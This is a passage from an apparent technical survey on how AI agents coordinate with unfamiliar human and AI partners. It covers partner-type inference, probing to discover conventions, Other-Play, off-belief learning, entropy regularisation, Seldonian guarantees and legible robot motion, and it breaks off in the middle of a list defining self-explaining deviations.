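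TALENTS is a system designed for human partners whose behaviour may change. To build it, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, recorded many simulated pairs playing a harder version of *Overcooked*, with two recipes and orders that expire. They trained a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a stretch of a player's behaviour into a short list of numbers and uses them to predict the player's next actions. Players who behave alike get similar numbers, so a standard clustering algorithm can sort the players into types without anyone naming the types. The network can also generate new partners of each type. The agent practises with these partners and learns which actions to favour with each type.

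With a new partner, TALENTS starts by giving every cluster the same weight. After each of the partner's actions, it raises the weights of the clusters that predicted the action well and lowers the others, much as Bayes' rule would. It then redistributes a small fraction of the total weight equally among all the clusters. This step, called fixed share, keeps the agent from becoming too certain to switch clusters.

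In the two-convention kitchen, plain Bayes' rule gives odds of about 18,000 to 1 for convention A after ten clockwise trips. If the person then switches to B, the agent needs to see eight anticlockwise trips in a row before it considers B more likely. If the agent shares out 5 per cent of the weight between the two conventions after every trip, the odds for A never get much above 24 to 1, and three anticlockwise trips are enough. But the agent is then never more than about 96 per cent sure which convention a partner follows, even if the partner has been perfectly consistent.

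Li and colleagues tested TALENTS with 12 simulated partners it had not trained with. They compared it with GAMMA, which also trains with generated partners but does not sort them into types, and with a single best response to the whole training population.

| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Best response to population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 461 | 418 | 387 |
| Hallway | 688 | 377 | 232 |
| Ring | 547 | 454 | 90 |
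| Forced Coordination | 28 | 41 | 70 |

The exception is Forced Coordination. Li and colleagues suggest that this kitchen requires such a strict division of labour that preparing for many kinds of partner, including uncooperative ones, does more harm than good. In another test, they replaced the partner halfway through the game. A version of TALENTS without fixed share continued to identify the partner as the original one, and its score dropped in the second half.

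In an online study, 119 people each played one four-minute round with each of the three agents. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the others, and people rated TALENTS as more fluent and trustworthy than the best-response agent. This is good evidence that recognising types helps with real partners, although the clusters may not correspond to conventions. The training partners included agents that earned extra reward for particular jobs, such as boiling rice or washing dishes, so a cluster may reflect a preference or a level of skill. The distinction may not matter for playing the next few seconds well, but it does matter if the agent is trying to predict whether the partner would be equally happy doing things another way.

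### When watching is not enough

An agent in the ring kitchen might be unsure whether the person always goes clockwise or copies the agent. If the agent keeps going clockwise, the person will too in either case. Every trip is equally likely under both hypotheses, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds unchanged, even after a thousand trips. The agent can tell which is true only by going anticlockwise.

If clockwise and anticlockwise are equally good, an agent whose human partner goes clockwise has no reason to find out whether the partner would switch. But if anticlockwise is faster, an agent that only watches will follow the partner clockwise forever, even if the partner would gladly have switched.

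A test can also do permanent damage. Albrecht and colleagues describe a partner who cooperates as long as the agent does. Each time the agent deviates, there is a 10 or 50 per cent chance, depending on the partner's type, that the partner will never cooperate again. If the agent thinks the two types are equally likely and deviates once, it has a 30 per cent chance of losing the partner's cooperation for good. If that happens, it will be only 83 per cent sure that the partner is the less forgiving type, and the information will be useless. The agent should therefore keep cooperating, even though it will never learn which type it has met.

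### Exploring only when it is worth the cost

In *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003) have the agent judge each action by its expected immediate reward plus the value of the information it provides. That information may be about the game as well as the other player's strategy. In principle, the agent also considers how the action will influence the other player.

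One of their test games has two excellent conventions and one mediocre one. Both players receive the payoff in the table.

| | Partner picks X | Partner picks Y | Partner picks Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent picks X** | 10 | 0 | −20 |
| **Agent picks Y** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent picks Z** | −20 | 0 | 10 |

If the partner is equally likely to pick any option, X and Z average −3.3 and Y averages 0.67, so a player who considers only the present round will pick Y. How much a player should sacrifice to start matching on X or Z depends on how much later rewards matter. If each round counts for 95 per cent as much as the one before, matching on X forever earns a total of 200 and matching on Y forever earns 40. At 75 per cent, these totals fall to 40 and 8, and a single penalty of 20 is more than half the difference between them.

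Exact calculation is impractical even here, so Chalkiadakis and Boutilier tried two approximations. One looks a single step ahead, and the other samples five possible versions of the game to estimate how much the agent would gain by learning each action's true value. That gain is zero unless learning the value would change the agent's choice. If the agent's first choice turns out to be worse than its second, for instance, the gain is the difference between the two.

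They compared these agents with three optimistic algorithms, which keep trying for the best outcome. With the penalty at 20 and the 95 per cent discount, the optimistic algorithms reached X or Z in nearly all of their 30 runs. The sampling agents did so in 25 runs and the one-step agents in only 14, settling on Y in the other 16. Yet both kinds of Bayesian agent earned more reward than the optimistic algorithms, which incurred too many penalties along the way. When the researchers raised the penalty to 100 and gave the Bayesian agents good information about the possible rewards, they settled on Y in most runs. This was a sensible result, although it would count as a failure in a test that measured only how often players found the best convention.

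At the 75 per cent discount, the Bayesian sampling agent earned less than a general-purpose learning algorithm called WoLF-PHC. Both players used the same algorithm in every run, so these experiments do not show how a Bayesian agent would do with a different kind of partner. The Bayesian agents also predicted a partner's choices only from how often the partner had chosen each option before. Such an agent can learn a partner's habits, but it does not account for how its own probes may change them.

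### Probing human drivers

*Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for learning about a person from how they react to a robot's actions. In one example, a self-driving car does not know whether a nearby driver is paying attention. While the car stays in its own lane, attentive and distracted drivers behave much the same. If it edges towards the other driver's lane, an attentive driver will react and a distracted one may not.

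The car measures its uncertainty as entropy, which is highest when all possibilities are equally likely and zero when the car is certain. With two equally likely possibilities, the entropy is 1 bit. A manoeuvre that draws the same reaction from both kinds of driver will not reduce it at all. One that makes 80 per cent of attentive drivers brake and 30 per cent of distracted ones will reduce it by 0.19 bits on average, and one that makes 95 and 5 per cent brake will reduce it by 0.71. The car repeatedly plans a short way ahead and chooses the manoeuvre that scores best on

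expected reduction in entropy + λ × ordinary driving reward,

where the number λ sets how much safety and progress count relative to information.

To predict reactions, the researchers assumed that drivers act to maximise a reward, and estimated that reward from recordings of people in a simulator. They modelled the distracted driver by giving less weight to avoiding collisions. The car could edge into the next lane, brake lightly in front of the other car, or creep forward at an intersection, and it found each of these probes without being programmed to use them.

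The researchers then tested the car with eight people in a driving simulator. They asked the drivers to watch the road in some runs and to play a game on a phone in others. They compared the probing car with one that estimated the driver's state only by watching. The probing car assigned a higher probability to the driver's true state, whether attentive or distracted. It also backed off when the driver seemed distracted, by returning to its lane, braking less, or reversing out of the intersection. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, a later paper by Sadigh and colleagues, reports that probing improves efficiency as well as the car's estimates.

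The method was used to infer a driver's attention, which is not a convention, but it would also apply to an agent unsure whether a driver expects to go first or to give way. The agent would need to predict how each kind of driver would react, and a wrong prediction could make the probe misleading or dangerous. The formula also trades safety against information instead of ruling out unsafe probes, so if λ is too low, the car might take a real risk just to learn something. Sadigh and colleagues chose λ by experiment and list safe exploration among the problems still to solve.

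### ConventionPlay

An agent can also learn to probe without an explicit reward for information, if it trains with partners who make probing worthwhile. Developers usually prepare an agent to work with strangers by training it as a best response to a varied population of partners, each with a fixed convention. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) point out in *ConventionPlay* that such an agent learns to identify and follow its partner's convention but never learns to try for a better one, because none of its training partners could have switched.

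ConventionPlay adds partners who can switch, but only between some of the conventions. Training has three levels.

At level 0, the researchers trained 30 or 40 agents separately in self-play, then paired every agent with every other and recorded the scores in a cross-play table. Agents that share a convention do well with the same partners, so their rows in the table are similar. A clustering algorithm grouped agents with similar rows, and the researchers treated each group as a convention. They also tried matrix factorisation, which tries to reproduce the table from a small set of conventions and the degree to which each agent belongs to each one. Both methods need the number of conventions in advance, so the researchers set it using their knowledge of each task.

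Each level-1 agent is trained as a best response to level-0 agents that follow some of the conventions, at least two but never all. This makes it an adaptive partner that knows only those conventions. The final agent, at level 2, is trained as a best response to all the partners from levels 0 and 1 together. It can't tell at first whether a new partner is fixed or adaptive, or which conventions an adaptive partner knows. To score well, it has to try a better convention, see whether the partner follows, and give up if not. Its neural network has a memory, so it can base its actions on what has happened so far.

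Sriraman and colleagues used three tasks. In the matrix game, two players choose among eight actions in each of 20 rounds and score when they match. In the rendezvous task, two agents must meet at one of six landmarks, and each can see the other's velocity but not its destination. In Task-Relay, the agents build an object by one of five methods, such as welding or riveting. Only one agent can hold the object at a time, and changing tools is slow, so one should prepare the next tool while the other works. Each task has three versions. In the first, all conventions earn the same reward; in the second, some earn more than others; and in the third, each earns a different reward.

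In the matrix game, the researchers paired the agents with a fixed partner who followed the worst convention. ConventionPlay tried other actions for three to six rounds before adopting the partner's convention, while most of the other methods did so within one to three. When conventions differ in value, the researchers report that ConventionPlay gains 10 to 50 per cent with adaptive partners and loses 0 to 5 per cent with fixed ones. They report roughly equal results when conventions have the same value.

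The full scores are less uniform. The table below compares the average scores of the clustering version of ConventionPlay and the best of seven alternatives, as a percentage of the maximum for each task. The researchers trained the adaptive partners in the same way as level 1.

| Task and payoffs | Fixed: best alternative | Fixed: ConventionPlay | Adaptive: best alternative | Adaptive: ConventionPlay |
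|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix game, equal | 95.6 | 94.4 | 72.0 | 85.5 |
| Matrix game, some differ | 41.8 | 41.2 | 47.1 | 50.5 |
| Matrix game, all differ | 37.4 | 36.6 | 48.1 | 52.6 |
| Rendezvous, equal | 97.5 | 91.1 | 94.4 | 93.5 |
| Rendezvous, some differ | 66.0 | 65.8 | 62.9 | 72.6 |
| Rendezvous, all differ | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Task-Relay, equal | 90.0 | 83.1 | 82.7 | 83.2 |
| Task-Relay, some differ | 81.3 | 74.3 | 53.8 | 75.1 |
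| Task-Relay, all differ | 44.3 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

With fixed partners, ConventionPlay loses 7 points in two versions of Task-Relay and more than 6 in the rendezvous task with equal payoffs. The matrix-factorisation version loses more, with drops of 10 to 13 points in all three versions of Task-Relay and 19 in the rendezvous task with equal payoffs. So the claim that the loss is at most 5 per cent holds for the matrix game and for the rendezvous task with unequal payoffs, but not for Task-Relay. Each average comes from only five training runs, some of which varied a lot, so the exact sizes of the losses are uncertain.

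The table also makes ConventionPlay's results in the matrix game look better than they are. When all conventions differ in value, every method scores under 40 per cent of the maximum, because most fixed partners follow conventions that cannot reach it. Measured against the best possible score with each partner, ConventionPlay gets 86 or 87 per cent and the best alternative gets 95. Probing wastes several rounds with partners on poor conventions, but those rounds are worth few points, so the loss hardly affects the overall average.

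The gains with adaptive partners are large in Task-Relay, moderate in the rendezvous task, and only 3 to 5 points in the matrix game with unequal payoffs. This is a demanding test because it compares ConventionPlay with the best alternative in each row, and no single alternative does well throughout. In Task-Relay, many of the alternatives almost completely fail with adaptive partners because each agent waits for the other to choose a method. ConventionPlay breaks the deadlock by choosing one. The results were similar with a second set of adaptive partners, which the researchers programmed by hand to keep to a default until the agent tried something else the partners could do.

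Every partner in these experiments was a program. The adaptive ones changed convention within a single episode, and some of the hand-coded ones did so as soon as they saw an option they knew. Sriraman and colleagues also tested limits on how long partners stayed adaptable before settling on their latest action. ConventionPlay's advantage shrank as this period got shorter, and with the least adaptable partners it did slightly worse than the leading alternatives. Its performance with people would therefore depend on how quickly they notice a probe and how willing they are to change.

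### What probing costs with a person

Suppose an agent and a person earn 4 points a round with their current convention and would earn 10 with a better one. The agent probes by trying the better convention for one round, in which the pair score nothing. If the person then switches, the pair gain 6 extra points in every later round. Otherwise, they go back to earning 4. With 20 rounds left, including the probe, it is worthwhile if the person has more than a 3.5 per cent chance of switching.

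That assumes the person carries on as before after a failed probe. If the person becomes confused and the pair score nothing for another five rounds, the chance of switching must be above 18 per cent. Simulated partners with a fixed convention do not get confused, so the experiments with ConventionPlay leave out this loss. Sadigh and colleagues did not test whether drivers would accept being probed, and they warn that people may not react well. They also note that a probe can change what it is meant to measure, for example by making a cautious driver more aggressive.

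A person may also mistake a probe for a plan. Suppose the agent turns anticlockwise only to see what happens, and the person assumes that this is the new arrangement and turns round too. Having learned that the person adapts, the agent goes back to clockwise and meets them head-on, so the probe has disrupted the coordination they already had. The risk is smaller if the agent probes only with conventions worth keeping, because it can continue with the new one if the person follows. ConventionPlay tends to do this, since it gains nothing by steering a partner towards a worse convention.

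The agent must also give people enough time to respond. Suppose half of all people would eventually adapt, but each of them has only a 20 per cent chance of doing so in each round, because they are busy or have not yet understood. If a person has not adapted after four rounds, there is still a 29 per cent chance that they eventually will. An agent trained with quicker partners may treat those four rounds as proof that the person never will.

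## Policies that work without a shared convention

An agent that meets its partner only once, or cannot risk a failed probe, has no chance to learn the partner's convention. Its developers can instead train it not to rely on arbitrary conventions.

### Other-Play

In their paper on Other-Play, Hu and colleagues modify the game of ten identical levers so that a match on one of them scores 0.9 points instead of 1. Self-play agents always learn to pull one of the 1-point levers, but which one is random. Two agents trained separately therefore match about one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. If both had pulled the 0.9-point lever, they would have scored 0.9 every time.

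Other-Play modifies self-play so that agents choose the odd lever, worth 0.9 points. The developer first lists the game's symmetries, the relabellings of actions, observations and situations that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Any reshuffling of the nine 1-point levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9-point lever is not. Training then works like self-play, except that each player gets its own random relabelling from this list at the start of every game, so one player's lever 3 may be the other's lever 7.

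Self-play maximises *J*(π₁, π₂), the two policies' average score when played together. Other-Play maximises the average of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) over the symmetries φ on the list. "Always pull lever 3" scores 1 in self-play but 0.11 under relabelling, because the partner's lever 3 could be any of the nine. "Pull the 0.9 lever" scores 0.9 in both cases. In Cat and Dog, the score for either lamp code falls from 10 to 0 under relabelling, while removing the wall still scores 5.

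Hu and colleagues argue that developers who share no labels should all use Other-Play. Without shared labels, a training run is equally likely to produce a policy or any relabelled version of it, so in effect every agent plays a random mixture of these versions. Other-Play finds the policy whose mixture scores best, and a developer whose partner uses Other-Play cannot do better by switching to another rule.

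The odd lever is not a safe default, because it is a good choice only if the partner reasons the same way. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent trained as a best response to many self-play agents would pull a 1-point lever, because none of those partners ever pulls the odd one. By contrast, removing the wall works with any Bob who names the animal he sees.

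In Hanabi, the symmetries are the ways of swapping the five colours. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method, using networks of several sizes. Agents from an existing self-play method called SAD scored 23.97 when paired with themselves (self-play) but only 2.52 when paired with one another (cross-play). Adding Other-Play raised the cross-play score to 15.32 and hardly changed the self-play score. A version of SAD that also learned to predict which cards were playable scored 17.65 in cross-play without Other-Play and 22.07 with it.

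Agents from rival firms would differ in more than their network and random seed. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) wrote 22 variants of Other-Play for a newer test game called Yokai and discarded the 11 that played badly even with themselves. The remaining agents averaged 4.89 points with separately trained agents of the same variant and 4.85 with agents of other variants. The small difference is reassuring, although one team wrote all the variants and tested them in one game.

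### Missing symmetries and ties

Other-Play removes only the conventions that break a symmetry on its list. Suppose a developer lists "on" and "off" as interchangeable in Cat and Dog, but forgets that "cat" and "dog" are too. Alice can then leave the wall up when she sees a cat and remove it when she sees a dog, and Bob can guess "cat" whenever the wall is up. Swapping "on" and "off" doesn't affect this plan, which earns 7.5 on average, more than always removing the wall. But another run could just as easily learn the reverse plan, and an Alice from one run would average −2.5 with a Bob from the other.

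In Hanabi, one of the Other-Play agents similarly used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". That rule still holds if the colours are swapped, but a partner has no way to guess it.

Developers can also build the symmetries into the neural network itself, as in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022), but they still have to know what the symmetries are. In *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), Muglich, Forkel and colleagues use a program that learns them by looking for relabellings that turn one top-scoring way of playing into another, even if they change the rules. In their example, two players who both choose 0 get a point immediately, and two who both choose 1 get a point one step later. Swapping 0 and 1 is not a symmetry of the game because the timing differs, but the two conventions earn the same score and separate training runs can learn either.

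Agents trained with these broader symmetries did better in cross-play than agents trained with the game's own symmetries. But the set must not be too broad, because if it allowed every possible change to a policy, the agent would have to prepare for hopeless partners and would learn the best response to a random player. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) add in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* that the learned symmetries are only approximate and that the program may miss some.

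Treutlein and colleagues found a difficulty that remains even with a complete list. They first defined the task precisely as the label-free coordination problem. Each developer receives a copy of the same game with randomly chosen labels and uses an agreed algorithm to train a policy on it. The policies are translated back into common labels and paired. The goal is to find the algorithm with the highest average score.

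Other-Play does not always remove the need for a shared convention. Suppose two players choose between two levers, twice. They gain 1 point for a match and lose 1 for a mismatch, and each sees the other's choice after the first round. They can only guess in the first round. If they match, they can guarantee another match by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they mismatch, they guess again. Both plans average 0.5 points per game, the most that Other-Play can achieve, and training produced each plan about equally often. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they always mismatch after a first-round match, and average −0.5 points per game.

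The researchers fixed this by adding a tie-breaker. Each developer trains up to 32 policies, scores them with a randomly generated neural network that all developers share, and keeps the policy with the highest score. The researchers prove that Other-Play with a suitable tie-breaker solves the label-free problem, but they consider the solution unsatisfactory because a shared random network is just another arbitrary convention. "Repeat what worked" would be a more natural tie-breaker, but some games have no natural one. In a variant where the two players have slightly different tasks, one particular player switches levers after a failure under Other-Play. If two developers' agents disagree about which player that is, both may switch and fail again.

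Treutlein and colleagues would prefer that both players choose at random after a failure, but Other-Play does not learn this because random choice scores lower in training. They conclude that developers should share only high-level ideas, not code, parameters or random seeds, though they admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague.

### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning is designed to keep an agent from making the inferences that arbitrary conventions depend on. During training, the agent treats all past actions as if a random player had taken them, but expects everyone to play well from then on.

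In Cat and Dog, Bob assumes that Alice acts at random. She would then turn the lamp on as often for a cat as for a dog, so seeing it on gives him no information about the animal, and he declines to guess, for a reward of 0.5. If the wall is gone, he can see the animal whatever Alice's reasons were, so he names it for 10. Alice expects Bob to act this way. Using the lamp is therefore worth 0.5 to her, ending the game 1, and removing the wall −5 + 10 = 5, so she removes the wall.

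If Alice played a plain best response to a random player, she would not show Bob the animal. She would expect him to answer at random even if he saw it, so she would end the game for 1 point rather than spend points to show it to him. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu and colleagues trained ten agents with each method and paired them all. Self-play pairs scored 10 about half the time and −10 the rest. The best responses to a random player ended the game, and the off-belief agents scored 5 with every partner.

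The general rule starts from a policy π₀, usually a random player, and computes a new policy π₁:

π₁(*a* | τ) ∝ exp(*Q*(*a* | τ)/*T*).

Here τ is everything the agent has seen and done so far, and *Q* is the average score from taking action *a* when π₀ produced the past and π₁ will produce the future. The small number *T* sets how often the agent picks an inferior action. Hu and colleagues prove that each π₀ leads to exactly one π₁. The value of the last move depends only on the rules and π₀, so it is fixed, which fixes the value of the move before it, and so on back to the start. They also prove that if π₀ ignores private information, as a random player does, then as *T* shrinks, π₁ approaches the best policy based on a literal reading of signals.

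The proof requires players to take turns. Developers can convert a simultaneous game by having the players choose in sequence without seeing each other's choice, but the results may be poor. In the game with the odd lever, the second player would assume that the first had pulled one of the ten levers at random, so each 1-point lever would be worth 0.1 on average and the odd one 0.09. The second player would then choose a 1-point lever at random, the first would do the same, and they would average 0.11 points, compared with 0.9 for Other-Play.

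Computing exact beliefs is infeasible in Hanabi, so Hu and colleagues train a second network to predict a player's hidden cards from a game's history, as though π₀ had made every move. At each turn, the agent samples a possible hand from this network, simulates its move with that hand and then its partner's reply, and learns from the simulated result. With a random player as π₀, the agents scored 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play. Both the colour and the rank were known for more than 60 per cent of the cards they played.

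Developers can then repeat the procedure with π₁ in place of the random player. The level-2 agent assumes its partner has been playing sensibly, so it can infer more from a hint than its literal content. By level 4, the self-play score had risen to 24.10 and the cross-play score to 23.76. In theory every level has a single answer, but in Cat and Dog the higher levels began to differ between runs. Hu and colleagues attribute this to situations that rarely come up in training. For example, a level-1 Alice hardly ever uses the lamp, so a level-2 Bob has few examples to learn its meaning from.

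### High-entropy training

Forkel and colleagues found that ordinary self-play can also produce compatible agents if developers change one setting, the entropy coefficient α. Many training algorithms give agents a small bonus for acting randomly, which keeps them exploring, and α sets the size of that bonus.

The driving table shows why a large bonus helps. If both drivers keep right with probability *p*, keeping right scores 2*p* − 1 more than keeping left. With the bonus, training can settle only where

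log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = (2*p* − 1)/α.

At α = 0.25, both drivers can end up keeping to the same side 98 per cent of the time, either right or left depending on which way they happened to lean early on. Once α reaches 0.5, the bonus outweighs any early lean, and the only solution is *p* = 0.5.

Forkel and colleagues prove that every cooperative game of the kind they study has such a threshold. Above it, training has only one possible end point, whatever the starting policy, and that end point respects all the game's symmetries without the developer having to list them. The theorem assumes that the program stores a separate number for every action in every possible history, and that training follows the exact direction of improvement in infinitely small steps. Real training uses neural networks and takes finite steps in noisy directions. An earlier version of the paper extended the proof to noisy,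 finite steps, but the researchers withdrew that part after finding a mistake. They still believe the claim is true.

Agents trained with a large bonus act too randomly to score well, so after training the researchers have them always take their most probable action. The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi from two papers that used different networks, so small differences between scores mean little.

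| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play, α = 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 | Forkel and colleagues |
| High-entropy self-play, α = 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 | Forkel and colleagues |
| Off-belief learning, level 6 | 24.35 | 24.30 | Forkel and colleagues |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | Hu and colleagues |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | Hu and colleagues |

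With three players, the same change in α raised the cross-play score from 3.57 to 24.28. These agents score far more than the level-1 agents that read hints literally, so they must be using conventions that give hints extra meaning. Every training run arrives at compatible conventions, but a person may not know them.

The method fails when a good plan depends on the partner acting reliably. Forkel and colleagues tried a version of Cat and Dog with a 3-point penalty for removing the wall, and a large enough bonus led the agents to remove it. When they raised the penalty to 8, removing the wall was still worth 2 points, compared with 1 for ending the game. But a Bob trained with a large bonus often misnames an animal he can see, so Alice learned to end the game. In Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to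 play. The results in Overcooked were better. Cross-play scores in some kitchens were still rising at α = 0.5, whereas earlier work had used at most 0.1.

### Guarantees from recorded games

Unlike these methods, Seldonian reinforcement learning limits how badly an agent may do with a particular group of teammates. The user defines unacceptable behaviour and sets the confidence level with which the algorithm must avoid it. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to an agent joining unfamiliar teammates.

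Their algorithm needs records of past games with the teammates, a list of types the teammates might belong to, and several candidate policies for the agent. It uses part of the records to estimate how the task works and which types the teammates are, and the rest to estimate how each candidate would have done, giving more weight to games in which the recorded agent acted as the candidate would have. It then calculates a cautious lower limit on each candidate's average result. Among the candidates whose lower limit meets the user's standard, it returns the one with the highest estimated reward, or "no solution" if none qualifies.

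Suppose a user wants 95 per cent confidence that a warehouse robot will finish at least 95 per cent of its trips without a collision, and a candidate policy is estimated to achieve 96 per cent. If that estimate came from 100 trips, the lower confidence limit would be about 93 per cent and the algorithm would reject the policy. With 10,000 trips, the limit would be 95.7 per cent and the algorithm would accept it.

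Zorzi and colleagues compared the Seldonian algorithm with a simple method that picked the candidate with the highest estimated reward. In a small game where three agents advance by choosing the same action, 10 to 25 per cent of the policies the simple method picked broke the user's standard, and none of the Seldonian algorithm's did. In a two-player version of blackjack, the Seldonian algorithm needed about 5,000 recorded games before it began to return policies. With very few games and the less strict of two statistical tests, it occasionally returned a bad policy.

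The guarantee covers the average over many games, so a single game can still go badly. It also holds only if the teammates behave as they did in the records and do not react to the agent's new policy. It may therefore suit partners who keep a fixed convention and whom the developers have already observed, but it does not cover partners who adapt or strangers who use a different convention.

### The price of avoiding conventions

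The most obvious drawback of doing without a shared convention is a lower score. In Hanabi, the off-belief agents that read hints literally scored about 3 points less than the level-4 agents.

Off-belief learning gives up more in a long interaction, because it discards any convention that partners form as they play. Hayler and colleagues note this, and Hu and colleagues list it among the method's limits. After reading Alice's lamp correctly nine times in a row, an off-belief Bob would still treat it in the tenth round as though a random player had set it. Other-Play can keep such a convention because each player's relabelling lasts for the whole game, which is why its agents could learn to repeat a lever choice that had worked.

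Methods that ignore labels also miss any useful information in them. In one small card game, Hayler and colleagues found that programs written by language models earned nearly the maximum reward by matching A with 1 and C with 2. Other-Play would treat these labels as meaningless and choose a safer option with a lower reward.

Agents without a shared convention sometimes have no basis for coordinating. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, had two agents try to pick the same one of five cards. Agents trained with Other-Play or a large entropy bonus did no better than chance (20 per cent) in cross-play, where partners come from different training runs. The researchers also trained agents to attend to the same card as their partner, whose attention they could see during seven steps of preparation. These agents matched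 82 per cent of the time in cross-play. The comparison is uneven, because the other agents received no information about their partner during the game. However, agents that saw their partner's attention but weren't trained to focus on the same card also stayed at chance, so the extra information was not enough by itself.

The differences were smaller in a kitchen where only one cook knows the recipe. The average cross-play scores were 132 for the agents that shared attention, 125 for high-entropy training, 117 for Other-Play and 104 for ordinary self-play. The scores varied enough between runs that the shared-attention agents' lead over high-entropy training could be due to chance.

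A more basic objection is that people do not settle on symmetric solutions. Where everyone keeps right, a robot that treats left and right as interchangeable might needlessly slow down for every oncoming person. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) raises this objection to Other-Play, equivariant networks and off-belief learning. These methods train agents to avoid specialised conventions, so the agents cannot coordinate with partners who use such conventions.

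Hayler and colleagues reply that a poor default is still better than a confident mismatch. Some evidence for this comes from Hanabi, where people do use conventions. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board-game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. With the Other-Play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85 per cent. These averages count the cards played before the last life was lost. The test used only one agent of each kind, but the gap is large.

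The reply works only if the default does not depend on the partner making the same choice. Removing the wall and slowing down both meet that condition, but pulling the odd lever does not. If 40 per cent of people pulled the leftmost lever because it came first, and 30 per cent pulled the odd one, an agent would average 0.4 by pulling the leftmost lever and 0.27 by pulling the odd one.

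## Sending and reading signals when the code may not be shared

People almost always rely on some conventions when they communicate. They point, hint and abbreviate, and expect their partner to work out the rest. An agent's signals to a person need to make sense to someone who does not know its conventions. When the person signals, the agent has to decide how much to infer from what they said or did.

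### Moving so that the goal is clear

People watch a robot's movements to see what it will do next, so the movements work as signals even if nobody designed them to. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can work it out quickly and confidently.

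Moving predictably can conflict with making the goal clear early. If two cups stand close together, the predictable reach for the right-hand cup is a straight line, but the first part of that line would suit the left-hand cup almost as well. A reach that swings out to the right looks less natural but makes the goal clear sooner.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that observers expect efficient movement. Let *C* be the cost of a movement, such as its length. Once the hand has moved from its start *S* to a point *Q*, the observer gives each possible goal *G* the probability

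P(*G* | path so far) ∝ P(*G*) × exp(−*C*(path so far) − *V*_G(*Q*)) / exp(−*V*_G(*S*)),

where P(*G*) is the goal's prior probability and *V*_G(*Q*) is the lowest cost of getting from *Q* to *G*. A goal becomes more likely if the path so far would be an efficient way to begin a trip there. The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out.

Suppose the cups are 50 cm in front of the hand, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right, and every 2 cm of movement adds a penalty of 1. On a straight reach for the right-hand cup, the hand is 2 cm to the right after moving 10 cm forward. It is then 40.8 cm from the right-hand cup and 41.8 cm from the left-hand one, so the observer is 62 per cent sure of the goal. If the hand is already 10 cm to the right by that point, the distances are 40.0 and 44.7 cm, and the observer is 91 per cent sure. This detour makes the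 reach about 3 cm longer.

The robot scores a complete movement by averaging the probability of its true goal *G*\* over time, with more weight on the early moments:

legibility = ∫ P(*G*\* | path up to *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The weight *f*(*t*) can be the time remaining. The planning program starts from the most efficient path and adjusts it repeatedly to raise the score. This produces exaggerated movements, even though the program has no explicit instruction to exaggerate. With three objects in a row, however, the most legible reach for the middle one is direct, because a swing to either side would suggest a neighbouring object.

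Dragan and Srinivasa tested the idea on 432 people, using videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human arm. Some viewers stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. They averaged 6.75 with the legible movements and 5.73 with the predictable ones on a score combining speed and accuracy, a significant but small effect. Other viewers rated how well each movement matched what they had expected. For HERB, they rated the straight reach no higher than the curved one. The researchers then asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach, and got five different answers. Legible motion depends on the observer and the robot having the same idea of an efficient movement, even though it needs no agreed code.

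Exaggeration also has a limit. The formula allows only for the listed goals, so the program can keep raising the score with ever stranger paths. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore cap the path's cost. In a second study, legibility rose as they raised the cap from its minimum to 40, then levelled off. Another 90 people saw only the first half of a movement. Those shown the most exaggerated version, capped at 320, were less confident about the goal than those shown the version capped at 40, and more inclined to believe that the robot was heading for neither object.

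An agent in the ring-shaped kitchen could use the same method to show which way it plans to circle, by turning early and keeping well to one side. The person would not need to know the agent's convention beforehand.

### Odd actions with one sensible reading

A sender can also do something that would normally be a mistake, and rely on the partner to realise that it isn't one. *Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination* (Hu, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who rang the emergency services in Oregon and ordered a pizza. The dispatcher said it was the wrong number, but the caller insisted. The dispatcher then realised the caller was in danger and could not speak freely, and sent help.

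A self-explaining deviation, as they define it, starts from a baseline policy that both partners normally follow, and that each knows the other follows. It consists of an unusual action by one partner, Alice, and a response by the other, Bob, that together meet three conditions:

- Given what Alice knows, the two actions should earn at least as much as carrying on with the baseline.
- Alice's action is so unlikely under the baseline that Bob will notice it.
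- Bob can work out his response from her action and what they both know, without any private information.

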